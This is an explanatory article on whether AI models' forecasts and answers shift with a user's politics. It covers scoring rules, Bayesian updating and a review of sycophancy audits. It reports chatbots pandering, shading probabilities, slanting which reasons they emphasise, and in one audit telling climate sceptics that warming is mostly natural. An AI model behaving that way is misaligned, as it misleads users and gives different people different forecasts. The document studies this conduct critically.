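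Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as measures of what a policy does. Governments tend to restrict migration when it is high, as Rishi Sunak's did when the numbers reached a record. Years with new restrictions may therefore show high net migration even if every restriction works. The gap between the 20% and the 40% is not simply the effect of the rule, because it also reflects whatever else would tend to be true if the government went ahead. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check than ordinary ones, because only one of the two conditions will occur, so the other forecast can't be scored.

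### Scoring the forecast

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 35% that net migration will rise scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225 if it rises and 0.35² = 0.1225 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

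The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its actual probability. To see why, suppose the probability is p and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. If p is 35%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.2275. Hedging to 50% or telling a user 20% adds 0.0225.

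Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and result, rather than its square, a forecaster who believes 35% expects a penalty of 0.455 for saying 35% but only 0.35 for saying 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Because the Brier score doesn't, developers can also use it in training.

Because the score squares each error, shading a forecast slightly for political reasons barely worsens it. Shifting an honest 35% to 40% to please somebody adds 0.0025 to the expected score. On a single question, luck moves the gap between the honest and the shaded score by around 0.05, so it would take about 1,500 independent questions to be reasonably sure from results alone that an assistant was shading by five points. An assistant can therefore pander a fair amount and still have a good average score.

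The *pinball loss* is a proper score for whole distributions. It scores each stated percentile separately. If x is the forecast for the percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th) and y is the outcome, the loss is τ(y − x) when the outcome is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) when it is below. At the 90th percentile, the loss for a forecast that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the forecaster does best by choosing an x that the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Averaging the loss over every percentile and doubling it gives another common score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

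The table compares the forecast above with one that has the same median but an 80% range of only 30,000 to 70,000. It adds up each forecast's losses at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

| Published figure | Loss for −40,000 to 140,000 | Loss for 30,000 to 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 20,500 | 6,500 |
| 140,000 | 63,000 | 119,000 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if the figure lands close to the median, and much worse if it doesn't. An assistant can't improve its expected score by widening its ranges to be safe or narrowing them to sound expert.

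### How well language models forecast

Most published comparisons of language models with people cover models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence about past models than current ones. According to the review of earlier work in *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than answering 50% to every question. Searching the news and averaging several models' forecasts helped a great deal. The combined forecasts of twelve models then matched those of a crowd of 925 people over three months, but that tournament had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

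ForecastBench, a continuously updated test by Karger and colleagues, gives a clearer measure because it compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* reports that in ForecastBench's early results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. The best models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. Misreporting a probability raises the expected Brier score by the square of the error, so if the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, the extra 0.04 scored by the best models on their own would be equivalent to misreporting every probability by 20 percentage points.

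The gap had narrowed by October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. By the same calculation, that gap is about 14 points. Professional forecasters also still beat the best bots in mid-2025 tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The 2025 gap may no longer exist, though a trend line can't establish how well today's models forecast.

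A model can be well informed and still overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Nel on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The leading models of the time were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than quoting the base rate would have. In the migration example, allowing for this overconfidence would mean giving a range like 30,000 to 70,000.

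These results don't show whether models do better or worse on political and social questions than on others. Average scores by subject can't show this either, because the p(1 − p) term differs between subjects. Everyone gets low Brier scores on questions with near-certain answers, and even a perfect forecaster gets a high one on a close election. A fair comparison scores models and skilled people on the same questions within each subject. It also uses only questions that were still open when the model answered, since otherwise the model may remember the result or find it in a search.

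Access to recent information probably matters more for the net migration question than any general skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* notes that early models without search did little better than chance. The 77,000 figure is nine days old. An assistant with the OBR's October forecast but not the November release would compare 120,000 or more with the 171,000 for 2025. It could then tell both users with great confidence that net migration was falling towards a level it had already passed.

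## How much a user's politics should change the estimate

The assistant based its 35% chance that UK net migration will rise on official figures and forecasts, not on who was asking. But a user who says the number is bound to go up is also making a forecast, and that can be evidence. How far the assistant should move its estimate depends on how much more often people like this user predict a rise when one is coming than when one isn't.

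### Applying Bayes' rule to an opinion

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if a rise follows) / P(evidence if no rise follows)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence changes nothing.

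Suppose an assistant puts the chance of an increase in some contested trend at 30%, and the user predicts an increase. Supporters of the user's party predict an increase 62% of the time when one follows and 58% of the time when none does. (These percentages are invented.) In 1,000 such cases there would be 300 increases, and the supporters would predict 186 of them. They would also predict an increase in 406 of the other 700 cases. Of their 592 predictions of an increase, 186 would be correct, which is 31%.

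So the user's opinion raises the estimate by about one percentage point. The likelihood ratio is only 1.07, because these supporters predict an increase almost as often when none is coming as when one is. If the user had predicted no increase, the estimate would have fallen to 28%. Both changes are smaller than the error in most forecasts, so an assistant could reasonably stay at 30%.

An assistant that answers 45% is being sycophantic. One supporter's prediction would justify that answer only if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which would require these supporters to predict increases about 32% of the time when none followed, instead of 58%. Ten supporters who all predicted an increase would also justify 45%, but only if each had reached that view independently. Supporters of one party tend to follow the same news and politicians, so ten of them may be repeating one opinion.

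### Labels, local knowledge and sources

A user's party alone is even weaker evidence than a user's prediction. "I vote Conservative" would be evidence about next year's migration only if, given the same data available today, Conservatives made up a different share of users before a rise than before a fall. There is no obvious reason why they would. Party support may well respond to migration, but an assistant that has the migration figures and the polls has already taken that into account.

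A user's politics can, in principle, affect how much weight their prediction deserves. Suppose supporters of the governing party predict an increase 12% of the time when one follows and 8% of the time when none does. The gap is four points, as before, but the likelihood ratio is now 1.5, so a prediction of an increase from one of them would raise the 30% estimate to 39%. Predictions that go against the interest of the user's own party deserve more weight. However, an assistant will almost never know these percentages for a given party and trend, so it would be guessing from a stereotype. It does better to ask the user what the prediction is based on.

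The answer may justify a large change in the estimate. For example, a user who works in university admissions might report that deposits from overseas students are up by a third. If people in that job see such a jump 60% of the time before a rise in migration and 30% of the time otherwise, the assistant's estimate should go from 30% to 46%. The 45% that was sycophantic in the earlier case would now be about right. The assistant should still allow for the possibility that the university is drawing students away from other universities, or that the user is exaggerating.

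A source the user cites can matter even more. If a user pastes in the ONS bulletin with the November figures, the assistant should change its forecast a great deal if it hadn't seen those figures, and not at all if it had already read the bulletin. It should respond the same way whichever party the user supports.

### What partisans believe about facts

Research on partisans' factual beliefs, most of it American, gives some idea of how informative a user's opinion is likely to be. In *Beyond the Running Tally*, Bartels (2002) analysed a 1988 survey that asked how conditions had changed since 1980, a period mostly under the Republican Ronald Reagan. Inflation had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%, but more than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse, compared with 13% of strong Republicans. In 2000, after eight years under the Democrat Bill Clinton, strong Republicans on average thought crime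 had got slightly worse and strong Democrats thought it had got slightly better. The gap on crime was less than a third of the gap on inflation.

The political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green argued that partisans learn roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, because opinion in both parties rises and falls together. Bartels replied that people who interpret the same evidence in the same way should move closer together rather than in parallel. Suppose one person expects net migration of 160,000 and another expects 40,000, and both see new evidence that is as reliable as their own earlier belief. Each should move halfway from their earlier estimate to the new evidence, so the gap between them should halve from 120,000 to 60,000, whatever the evidence shows. If the gap doesn't shrink, something else is keeping their estimates apart. But people's bias towards what they already believe may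 be modest, as it was in an experiment on political facts in Hill's *Learning Together Slowly*, where people moved about 73% as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Some of the gap may not reflect beliefs. People can answer a survey to show support for their party, especially when they lose nothing by being wrong. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people small sums for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply, and many people were aware that they didn't know the answers.

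Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked people about economic facts such as unemployment and the federal debt. They measured bias as the share of errors that favored the respondent's party minus the share that didn't. Paying $1 or $2 per correct answer cut this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the second of their two surveys, an on-screen appeal for accuracy reduced it about as much as payment did. When the questions mentioned President Bush, payments and appeals had only about half as much effect, though that difference could have been due to chance. A user who opens with a complaint about the government is in a similar position, because the topic is already political and nobody is paying for accuracy.

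The questions in these studies were about the present or the past. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked people about the future, which is closer to the assistant's task. They had people forecast inflation over the coming year in September 2024 and again in March 2025, after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among people paid a flat fee, Democrats' forecasts rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. New policies could justify raising or lowering a forecast, but hardly both at once, so these forecasts reflected who was president more than where prices were heading. When the researchers offered up to $10 for accuracy, payable a year later, the gap between the parties shrank by about 70%.

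Other studies suggest that more of the disagreement is sincere. Rholes and Wabitsch note that when Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid for correct answers on politicised topics such as climate change and firearm sales, the partisan gap fell by only a third. Peterson told PsyPost that the gap might shrink further on topics where being wrong has greater consequences (*The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*). Graham and Yair (2023) encouraged people to answer honestly about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Republicans' answers moved by at most two percentage points, and in three of five comparisons they moved in the wrong direction. Fahey (2022) also failed to reduce Republicans' endorsement of false claims by encouraging accuracy. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that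 a study after Donald Trump's return to office found signs that partisan views of the economy were sincere.

Payment may work better for economic quantities than for claims that have become tests of loyalty. The studies also used different methods, and asking people to be honest is a weaker incentive than paying them. Some answers may be neither sincere nor insincere, because many people have no settled belief until someone asks. The review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes many survey answers as constructed on the spot.

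The dispute matters little to an assistant. If the user is cheering, the stated prediction isn't their real forecast. If the user is sincere but the belief comes from party loyalty, they would believe much the same thing whether or not a rise is coming, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Removing the bias also adds little knowledge. In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, payment raised the share of correct answers only from 32% to 37%. The appeal for accuracy cut bias by about two-thirds but left the share of correct answers at about a third. Graham and Yair (2025) found the pattern described in their title, *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, when they asked people to tell facts from opinions.

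### Measuring the excess with BASIL

If some movement towards the user can be rational, a test for sycophancy needs to separate the rational part from the rest. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed one that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They asked a language model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions:

- **Abstract:** the model gets a piece of evidence and nobody's opinion.
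- **Third-party:** a person with a common first name believes the outcome will happen because of that evidence.
- **User:** the prompt is the same, except that "I believe" replaces the named person's belief.

The third-party condition is a control. An opinion might contain information, but one attributed to "I" should not usually be more informative than one attributed to an unknown Emma or James.

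Their *descriptive measure* is how far the stated probability moves between conditions, in log odds. For the step from the named person to the user it is

ln(p_user / (1 − p_user)) − ln(p_third / (1 − p_third))

In log odds, the warranted move from 30% to 31% is 0.07, and the sycophantic move to 45% is 0.65.

The researchers used three tasks. In conversation forecasting, the model reads part of a real exchange and predicts how it ends, for example whether a negotiation produces a deal or whether an argument between Wikipedia editors turns into a personal attack. In the second task, the model judges whether an action is moral. In the third, it judges whether a behaviour is socially acceptable, with the country as the evidence. Another model wrote the evidence for the conversations and moral judgements. On average, two human annotators rated 77% of the evidence for conversations and 92% of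 the evidence for moral judgements as good.

The table gives the average shifts when the models stated a probability directly. The last column applies the full shift to an estimate of 30%, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Abstract to third-party | Third-party to user | Abstract to user | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 43% |
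| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 45% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 33% |

Every model moved significantly further when the opinion came from "I" than when it came from a named stranger. This is the cleanest comparison because only the speaker changes. The abstract prompt includes an instruction to suppose that the evidence is true, whereas in the other two the evidence appears only as somebody's reason, so part of the full shift from the abstract prompt to "I" may come from the wording. GPT-4o-mini moved mostly in response to the stranger, which looks more like excessive deference to any opinion than sycophancy toward the user. The full shift also depends on the method of asking. For the smallest Llama model, it fell from 1.16 to 0.51 when the researchers sampled five answers per question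 instead of one.

The *normative measure* is whether the user's opinion moves a model's estimate further from its own Bayesian answer. The researchers ask the model for its probability of the outcome before the evidence, and for the probability of the evidence with and without the outcome. They combine these using Bayes' rule and compare the result with the probability the model states. Suppose Bayes' rule gives 46%. If the model states 50% in the abstract condition and 58% to a user who favours the outcome, its error grows from 4 points to 12. If it states 35% and then 42%, it has also moved towards the user, but its error shrinks from 11 points to 4.

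The models were inconsistent even in the abstract condition, which included no user opinion. Their typical error (the root mean square) ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral. Across all cases, adding the user's opinion significantly increased the error only for the two Llama models, by 4 and 6 points. Atwell and colleagues then looked only at cases where a model moved towards the user. In these cases, the error rose by 3 to 21 points across models if the model had updated too much before seeing the opinion, and fell by 9 to 36 points if it had updated too little.

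In the over-updating cases, the error has to increase because a probability that is already too high goes higher, so only the size of the increase is informative. The decrease in error in the other cases shows that sycophancy can make a model that under-updates more accurate, but only by accident. An assistant that reacts too little to falling visa numbers will give a better forecast to a user who insists that migration is collapsing, and a worse one to a user who insists that it is soaring. It needs to respond more to the visa numbers.

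The normative measure also leaves the user's opinion out of the model's Bayesian answer, so it can count even the justified move from 30% to 31% as an error. This hardly matters when the opinion is uninformed, but it would wrongly penalise an assistant that learned something from the admissions officer. A fuller test would also ask the model how likely the user would be to hold this opinion if the outcome were going to happen, and how likely if it weren't.

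The models are small or dated by late 2026, and none of the tasks concerns a contested trend or mentions a party. BASIL is therefore more useful as a method than as a measurement of current assistants. (The researchers also used their Bayesian measure to train a model to be more consistent.)

### What the assistant may adapt

An assistant can adapt its answer to the user without changing its forecast. It can say "people arriving minus people leaving" to one user and "net migration" to another. It can give a councillor two sentences and a demographer two pages. It can also start with the user's worry, so the user who mentioned the borders might first hear how asylum seekers count toward the figure, and the one who mentioned hospitals might first hear about health and care visas.

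The central estimate of 50,000, the range from −40,000 to 140,000, and the 35% chance of a rise should stay the same for both users, and so should the wording of confidence. "Could well rise" and "unlikely to rise" are both defensible descriptions of 35%, but an assistant that chooses between them according to the user's party has given two forecasts. It does much the same if it adds extra caveats only when the forecast is unwelcome.

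A user's purpose can justify a different headline figure. For a housing planner who thinks a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus of the same size, the best figure to plan for is the 80th percentile of the forecast, about 109,000. The assistant can recommend that number if it labels it a planning figure and still gives 50,000 as its central forecast. A planner from any party who weighed shortages and surpluses the same way would get the same advice.

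### When only the emphasis changes

An assistant can also slant an answer through its choice of reasons, even if each one is accurate. Suppose it tells two users that there is a 35% chance of a rise. It tells the user who expects a rise only about the likely fall in departures, the OBR's projection and the higher levels of the 2010s. It tells the user who expects a fall only about the recent trend, the longer wait for permanent residence and the high months about to drop out of the annual total.

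Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why this can mislead even a perfectly rational user. If a chatbot picks examples because they fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample, each one raises the user's confidence without bringing the user closer to the truth. They tested this by asking 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might then see 8-10-12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess. When the chatbot chose such examples, 8% of participants found the rule, compared with 6% under GPT-5.1's default behaviour and 30% when the sequences were unrelated to their guess.

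These participants were playing a number game, not reading a forecast, and they had no stated probability to anchor their beliefs, whereas users would. Still, suppose each user treats the three reasons as new evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in the direction it points. The user who heard the reasons for a rise would go from 35% to about 65%, and the other would drop to about 14%. Both would be counting the reasons twice, since the 35% already includes them, but few people think about that when they read a chatbot's answer.

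The choice of reasons is part of the forecast, so users with different politics should all get the strongest reasons on each side. If someone asks only what could push migration up, a one-sided list is fair, because the question calls for one and anyone who asked it would get the same list. The order of the reasons can follow the user's concerns. But order has some influence, because people read openings more carefully, so the assistant should give the probability before any reasons.

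## How far chatbots' answers shift with the user's politics

The two users in the running example should get the same forecast. To test whether chatbots do this, researchers ask a chatbot the same question many times and change only the cues about the user's politics. The resulting change in its answers is called an *identity-conditioned shift*. It is separate from *baseline slant*, the political lean of a chatbot's answers when it has no cues about the user. Answers to opinion questions often shift a lot, while answers about settled facts usually shift little. No published audit appears to have measured this shift in forecasts of contested trends.

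### When users announce their party

Chatbots' answers shift some of the most when users state their politics outright. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put multiple-choice questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. Most questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them. They asked each of the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most without any introduction, then after the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and then as a "progressive Democrat".

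When users didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model, and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. It moved by at most five points when the user claimed to be a university researcher, so the larger shifts came from the stated party rather than from the introduction itself.

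A model may also infer the user's politics when nobody has mentioned them. Törnberg and Schimmel took 30 of the most partisan questions and had the models predict which answer the user wanted before giving their own. The models predicted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time with no introduction, compared with 87% for a user introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19% for one introduced as a conservative Republican. When the researchers asked who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-leaning slant in earlier audits came partly from models giving the answers they predicted an auditor would want.

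This could be true, but a model that treated the Democratic answer as better might also predict that a researcher wants it. The researchers also tried three ordinary characters: a student with civics homework, a retiree with a survey from the mail and an "ordinary American". Each of them moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative Republican did. If the slant came mainly from flattering academics, the retiree should have shifted the answers more.

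### Labels and opinions

Most people don't introduce themselves by party. The users in the running example each gave an opinion, one about the borders and one about hospitals and universities, and the assistant had to infer their politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of stated identity and stated opinion separately. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, turned each into a short news item with evidence for both sides, and had 13 models comment on it in up to 200 words. One item reported that stricter air-quality rules had raised both investment in renewable energy and costs for manufacturers.

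The model received a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

When users gave only a group label and no opinions, all 13 models moved towards the views typical of that group. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, moved by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Stated opinions also moved most of the models, but the ranking of models by how much they were affected was very different. Llama 3.3 70B was among the least affected by labels, yet its commentary differed by 10.3 points between users with right-wing and left-wing opinions. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. The rank correlation between susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions was −0.76. That figure is imprecise with only 13 models, but a model that is little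 affected by labels can clearly still be affected by opinions.

When the label and the opinion conflicted, the label sometimes won. Two models gave left-leaning opinions from users labelled "Committed Conservatives" a reply almost 7 points further right than their baseline. A conservative who had changed their mind on an issue would thus hear what conservatives are supposed to think about it. (The judges agreed with one another less on these combined cases, so the exact sizes are shaky.)

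Shifts caused by a label were also harder to spot. The judges found that the commentary left out one side's facts or arguments in 9% of cases without a cue, 20% with a label and 28% with an opinion.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, confirm that a user's stated politics changes chatbots' answers. They gave ten models questions about the United States, Britain and Australia from national election surveys, preceded by invented user biographies. The 2,700 biographies varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Ideology had far more effect than any other trait. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are among the newest models in any of these audits, had the smallest gaps.

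In other tests, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the question and gave no information about the user. Replacing one side's vocabulary with the other's, such as "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants", moved the answers by 0.74 points on average, but by only 0.28 on immigration. Changing the question's premise moved them by 1.14. On immigration, one premise might be that it puts pressure on public services and the other that it contributes to economic growth. The two users in the running example open their questions in a similar way. Part of the 1.14 may only be agreement with the premise, because the two versions made different claims.

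### Contested opinions and settled facts

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user revealed their politics. The user chatted about a topic for seven messages, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for an answer. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately, counting an answer that set out both sides without endorsing either as a refusal.

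When asked about abortion, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, it averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 always refused. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three-quarters of the time. When it answered, it averaged 8.21 for strong liberals and 0.09 for strong conservatives.

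If an auditor scores each refusal as a 5, most of these systems look centrist, but the average hides how much DeepSeek's answers swing and that Claude answers one group more readily. Forecasts could have a similar problem. An assistant that gives progressives a number but only tells conservatives that the outcome is uncertain has treated them differently, even if every number it gives is the same.

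The same systems' answers shifted much less on climate change. For four of the six systems, the average answers to strong sceptics and to users who strongly accepted the science differed by less than 0.2 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 0.02 points, compared with 3.58 on abortion. Gemma's answers stayed close to the scientific consensus, but only a little over half of its answers to sceptics included a position.

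Grok 4.3 did worst. Its average score was 9.64 when it had no information about the user, close to the consensus score of 10, but fell to 6.78 with strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics called the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

Every system agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so the four that didn't shift their answers on climate were able to adapt. Developers, or the training they chose, have made these systems adapt on some subjects but not others. This pattern can change quickly. Grok 3 agreed with users on both sides when Timoneda ran the abortion script on it in February 2026, but by July, Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives.

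### Whether answers move further to the right

The models' answers shifted about eight times as far for the conservative Republican as for the progressive Democrat on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the Wasserstein distance. It reflects how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match another set. The average shift was 0.081 to the right for the Republican and 0.010 to the left for the Democrat, and all six models shifted further for the Republican.

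The models' starting point explains much of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that chatbots are more sycophantic toward conservatives. The models already agreed with Democrats on 70–77% of the questions, so that share could rise by only 23 to 30 points but could fall by 70 or more. It rose by 10 to 17 points for the progressive and fell by 28 to 62 for the conservative. As a rough calculation using the middle of each range, the models moved about half of the available distance to the left and about three-fifths of it to the right, a much smaller difference than eight to one.

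Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models furthest to the left at baseline moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that the models were accommodating the user and had no fixed ideology. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because if all the models ended up in roughly the same place for a conservative user, those that started further left would have moved further, whatever the reason for the shift.

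Other audits don't find a general tilt to the right. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5's average on abortion was 6.79 when the user revealed nothing. It rose by 1.6 points for strong liberals and fell by 2.0 for strong conservatives, which is nearly symmetrical. Grok 4.3 favoured conservatives, but most of the other systems leaned towards liberal users more readily in the small talk before the direct question.

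Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry when they tested vocabulary and premises. Wording from the side that liberal biographies also favoured moved the answers 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording from the opposing side moved them 0.23. The direction of the larger shift therefore depends on the system, the cue and where the answers started. For the net migration question, these results can't be used to predict whether the user worried about the borders or the one worried about hospitals would get the more distorted number.

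### When the assistant has to infer the user's politics

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play five political characters, from far left to far right, and argue with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The characters revealed their politics through their arguments without naming their ideology. Each was told to persuade the chatbot and to end the conversation once it had succeeded or decided it never would. According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

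That range probably overstates the sycophancy. The characters themselves decided when the chatbot had agreed, and some of their positions were hard to reject, whoever the user was. The mainstream conservative, for instance, believed that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties.

The later questions are better evidence because they had factual answers and were worded identically for every character. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" roughly 60–70% of the time to the far-right character and more than 85% of the time to centrists and liberals. The softer answers usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied with the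 character's politics.

The chatbots' confidence ratings shifted more than their written answers. The researchers also asked how confident "we" can be, from 0 to 100, that the 2020 elections were secure, that global warming is man-made and that vaccines don't cause autism. Both chatbots gave different ratings to different characters, even on subjects where their written answers barely changed. A chatbot can slightly lower a confidence rating or a forecast without saying anything that sounds false. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because their characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real users do.

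In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, placed each one before a set of yes-or-no questions, and measured how likely two open models, Llama3 and Qwen3, were to answer "yes". Some questions concerned politically charged facts, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. The models gave more conservative answers after conversations with older people, and more liberal ones after conversations with women than with men.

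These are shifts by age and gender, because the data did not record anyone's politics. They don't fit a simple story of flattery either. Both models gave Black users more conservative answers than White users, which is the opposite of what a stereotype based on American voting would suggest. (Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so it is unclear what politics a model would have attributed to them.)

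The average effects were also small. The ones Kearney and colleagues plot for gender and ethnicity are roughly a tenth of a log-odds unit or less, and a tenth would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations per question, even differences this small can be statistically significant. The researchers who collected the conversations had asked some participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject, so the chatbots' answers may have depended on what people said as well as how they talked, although the paper's title mentions only how they talked.

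A longer chat history doesn't necessarily produce a larger shift. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The students then rated how well political explanations from two models, written with and without this history, reflected their own views. The history raised the ratings only when the model had correctly inferred the student's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

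GPT-4.1 Mini had at least a somewhat accurate idea of the politics of 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 of only 45%. (The paper's more striking figure, a 45% increase in sycophancy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is about agreeing with users in personal advice.)

The most realistic test is the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated them because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information about which answers were personalised.

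With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If slant follows a bell curve, that would move a typical answer from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial change in sources or tone.

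These results are preliminary. They may understate how much information about the user affects ChatGPT's answers, because models often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

A shift of 62 percentage points and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations look irreconcilable, but the two audits differ in almost every respect.

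| Audit | Source of the political cue | Form of the answer | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | one sentence naming a party | one letter | mostly opinions |
| Fu and colleagues | group description, opinion or both | short commentary | opinions |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | biography, or wording of the question | rating or free text | opinions |
| Timoneda | seven messages of conversation | free text | opinions and facts |
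| Bisbee and colleagues | a political argument | free text and 0–100 ratings | opinions and facts |
| Kearney and colleagues | someone's earlier conversation | yes or no | facts |
| Jain and colleagues | two weeks of queries | explanation | framing of political topics |
| Center for Information Technology Policy | ChatGPT's memory | free text | facts and voting advice |

Part of the difference comes from the units. Törnberg and Schimmel get their 28 to 62 points by counting the questions on which a model's answer changed from closer to the Democrats' to closer to the Republicans', so a small move across the midpoint counts as much as a complete reversal. On their distance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the same cue produced an average change of only 0.081.

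Forced choices can exaggerate a shift in a similar way. A model that slightly prefers option B to option C has to print one letter, so a small nudge can change the answer, whereas in free text it might only change an adjective. But the format can't explain all of the shift, since Fu and colleagues found large shifts in free text. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared the two formats directly. Vocabulary had more effect on multiple-choice answers in nine of ten models, but premises had more effect on free text in eight of ten.

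The topic of the question matters more. The best evidence comes from Timoneda, who used the same systems, script and scoring for abortion and climate change, yet GPT-5.5's answers moved by more than three points on one and hardly at all on the other. Some audits that found small effects asked mainly about facts, while those that found the largest effects asked for opinions.

The strength of the cue probably also matters a great deal. A user who writes "as a conservative Republican" has stated their politics, whereas a chatbot's memory of a user may contain only a recipe, a cover letter and one complaint about petrol prices. If a model correctly infers the politics of only 45% of its users and adapts only to them, the average shift across all users will be less than half the average for that group. An average of 0.10 standard deviations could therefore include considerably larger shifts for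 some users.

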